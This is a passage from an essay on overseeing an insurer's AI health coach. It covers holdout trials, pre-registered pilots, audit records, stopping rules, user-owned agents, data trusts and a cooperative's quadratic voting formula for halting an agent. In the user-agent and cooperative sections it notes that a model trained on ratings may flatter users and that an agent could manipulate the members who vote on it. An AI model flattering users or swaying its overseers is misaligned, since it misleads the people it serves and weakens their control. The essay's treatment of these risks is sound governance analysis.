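Suppose the insurer had left out 10,000 other members at random. Their bills average $5,300, and so do those of the 100,000 people who were offered the coach, including those who ignored it. The $20 million difference existed before the program, as in the Illinois trial. If bills varied as much as they did in that trial, chance could shift this comparison by about $140 per person either way. The result would rule out the saving of $200 per person that the operator reported, but not the $100 that would cover the program's cost. Keeping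 a holdout group every year would narrow that range and show whether later versions of the software did better. People in the group should get all their usual care, and the operator should not withhold a treatment known to prevent serious harm.

Publishing every result also guards against mistaking chance for a real saving. If an operator runs ten pilots of a useless program, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant saving. Requiring the operator to register each pilot before it begins would prevent it from reporting only the one that appeared to work.

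Six months later, an independent body could explain to users how the coach chose its messages and ask whether they are glad it influenced them. Suppose 70% of weekly users say yes but only 20% of the others do, for an overall figure of 40% among everyone offered the coach. The operator could survey only its active users and advertise 70%. Because some people will say yes out of politeness, the survey could also offer a choice between another year of coaching and a small payment.

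An auditor could find out why the program failed, but only with access to these records:

- the objective and its weights, in every version the operator has used;
- the actions the system could take, and a random sample of its decisions with the data behind them;
- results for everyone assigned to the program or the holdout group, including people who quit;
- all experiments, with the targets the operator set before each one;
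- contracts and staff bonuses that depend on the results.

In this case, the auditor might discover facts that would not appear in a report on savings. The auditor might find that the software's objective was days of app use, and that it sent most of its messages to people who already walked. Old versions of the analysis might show that the operator first defined "engaged" as monthly use, then changed it to weekly use after seeing the bills.

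Detailed audit logs improve accountability but endanger privacy, as Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) note in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*. To reduce that risk, auditors can work on the operator's own secure computers, with names removed. Their conclusions should be public, unlike those of the audits in Meta's settlement with the states, but should not include any conversations.

The insurer should write a stopping rule before the program starts. For example, the contract could end after 18 months unless average daily steps among everyone offered the coach are at least 300 higher than in the holdout group, and the program could pause immediately if serious injuries exceed a set rate. The evaluator should apply the rule, because the operator would lose its income if the program stopped. Without a stopping rule, the insurer would probably have renewed the coach because of the $20 million.

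### Agents that work for the user

Users could also have their own software to handle an institution's coach. Rosa's personal agent might read the messages from her insurer's quitting program and hold them back on a bad evening. It might also confirm to the insurer that she had finished the course, without sharing what she said. Ding and colleagues favor this kind of arrangement, in which the user owns the agent's memory and much of the software runs on her own device.

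Charging users $10 a month for an agent would keep advertisers out, but it would also exclude many of the people who most need help. An agent that earned commissions from gyms or drug companies would bring back the conflict of interest it was supposed to remove. An insurer or government could instead give people vouchers to spend on any agent that met basic standards, so that the payer did not choose the agent.

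Even if Rosa pays the whole bill, her agent runs on a model that a company trained. If the company trained it on users' ratings, it may flatter her. The next update may change how it responds when she says she wants a cigarette. Running it on her phone keeps her conversations private but doesn't change how it was trained. Ding and colleagues raise a related concern that a few institutions build and align the general-purpose models, while users differ in culture and in what they think makes a good life. Rosa would have more protection if she could move her agent's memory to a competitor's model, and if independent testers published how each model handled situations like her Friday evening.

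A data trust protects people as a group. Its trustees hold members' records and have a legal duty to the members. An operator has to apply for access and accept conditions, such as using the records only for coaching, and the trustees can cut off an operator that breaks the conditions. One person who withdraws her data hardly affects an operator, but a trust with 100,000 members can bargain. If the trust cost $1 million a year to run and members funded it equally, each would owe $10 a year. Charging operators for access would spare members that fee, but it would give the trustees a reason to approve requests they should refuse.

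In a cooperative, the users own the operator and elect its board. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, offer a mathematical model of how such a group could control an AI agent. In each period, members spend credits to support the agent or to halt it. The agent gets computing power for the next period only if support exceeds opposition by a set margin. The total for each side is

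(√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)²

where each *c* is one member's credits. Five supporters who spend 4 credits each produce a total of 100, while one opponent who spends 36 produces 36. The opponent spent more than all the supporters together, but broad support counts for more than one person's wealth. An outside safety limit applies however the members vote.

A cooperative's members would normally pay for its system through dues. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a foundation, a public computing program or the platform could subsidize the computing power. Most cooperatives could not afford to train a large model, so they would rent models from the same few companies, and those models would come with the same training.

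Under the formula, an agent that helps many people a little and harms a few badly would win the vote, so a cooperative would still need a stopping rule based on harm. Chandra and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem to be that the agent could manipulate the voters. This is especially serious for a coach whose job is to persuade the people who vote on it. The cooperative could hold the vote outside the app, send members the auditor's findings beforehand and forbid the coach to mention the vote.
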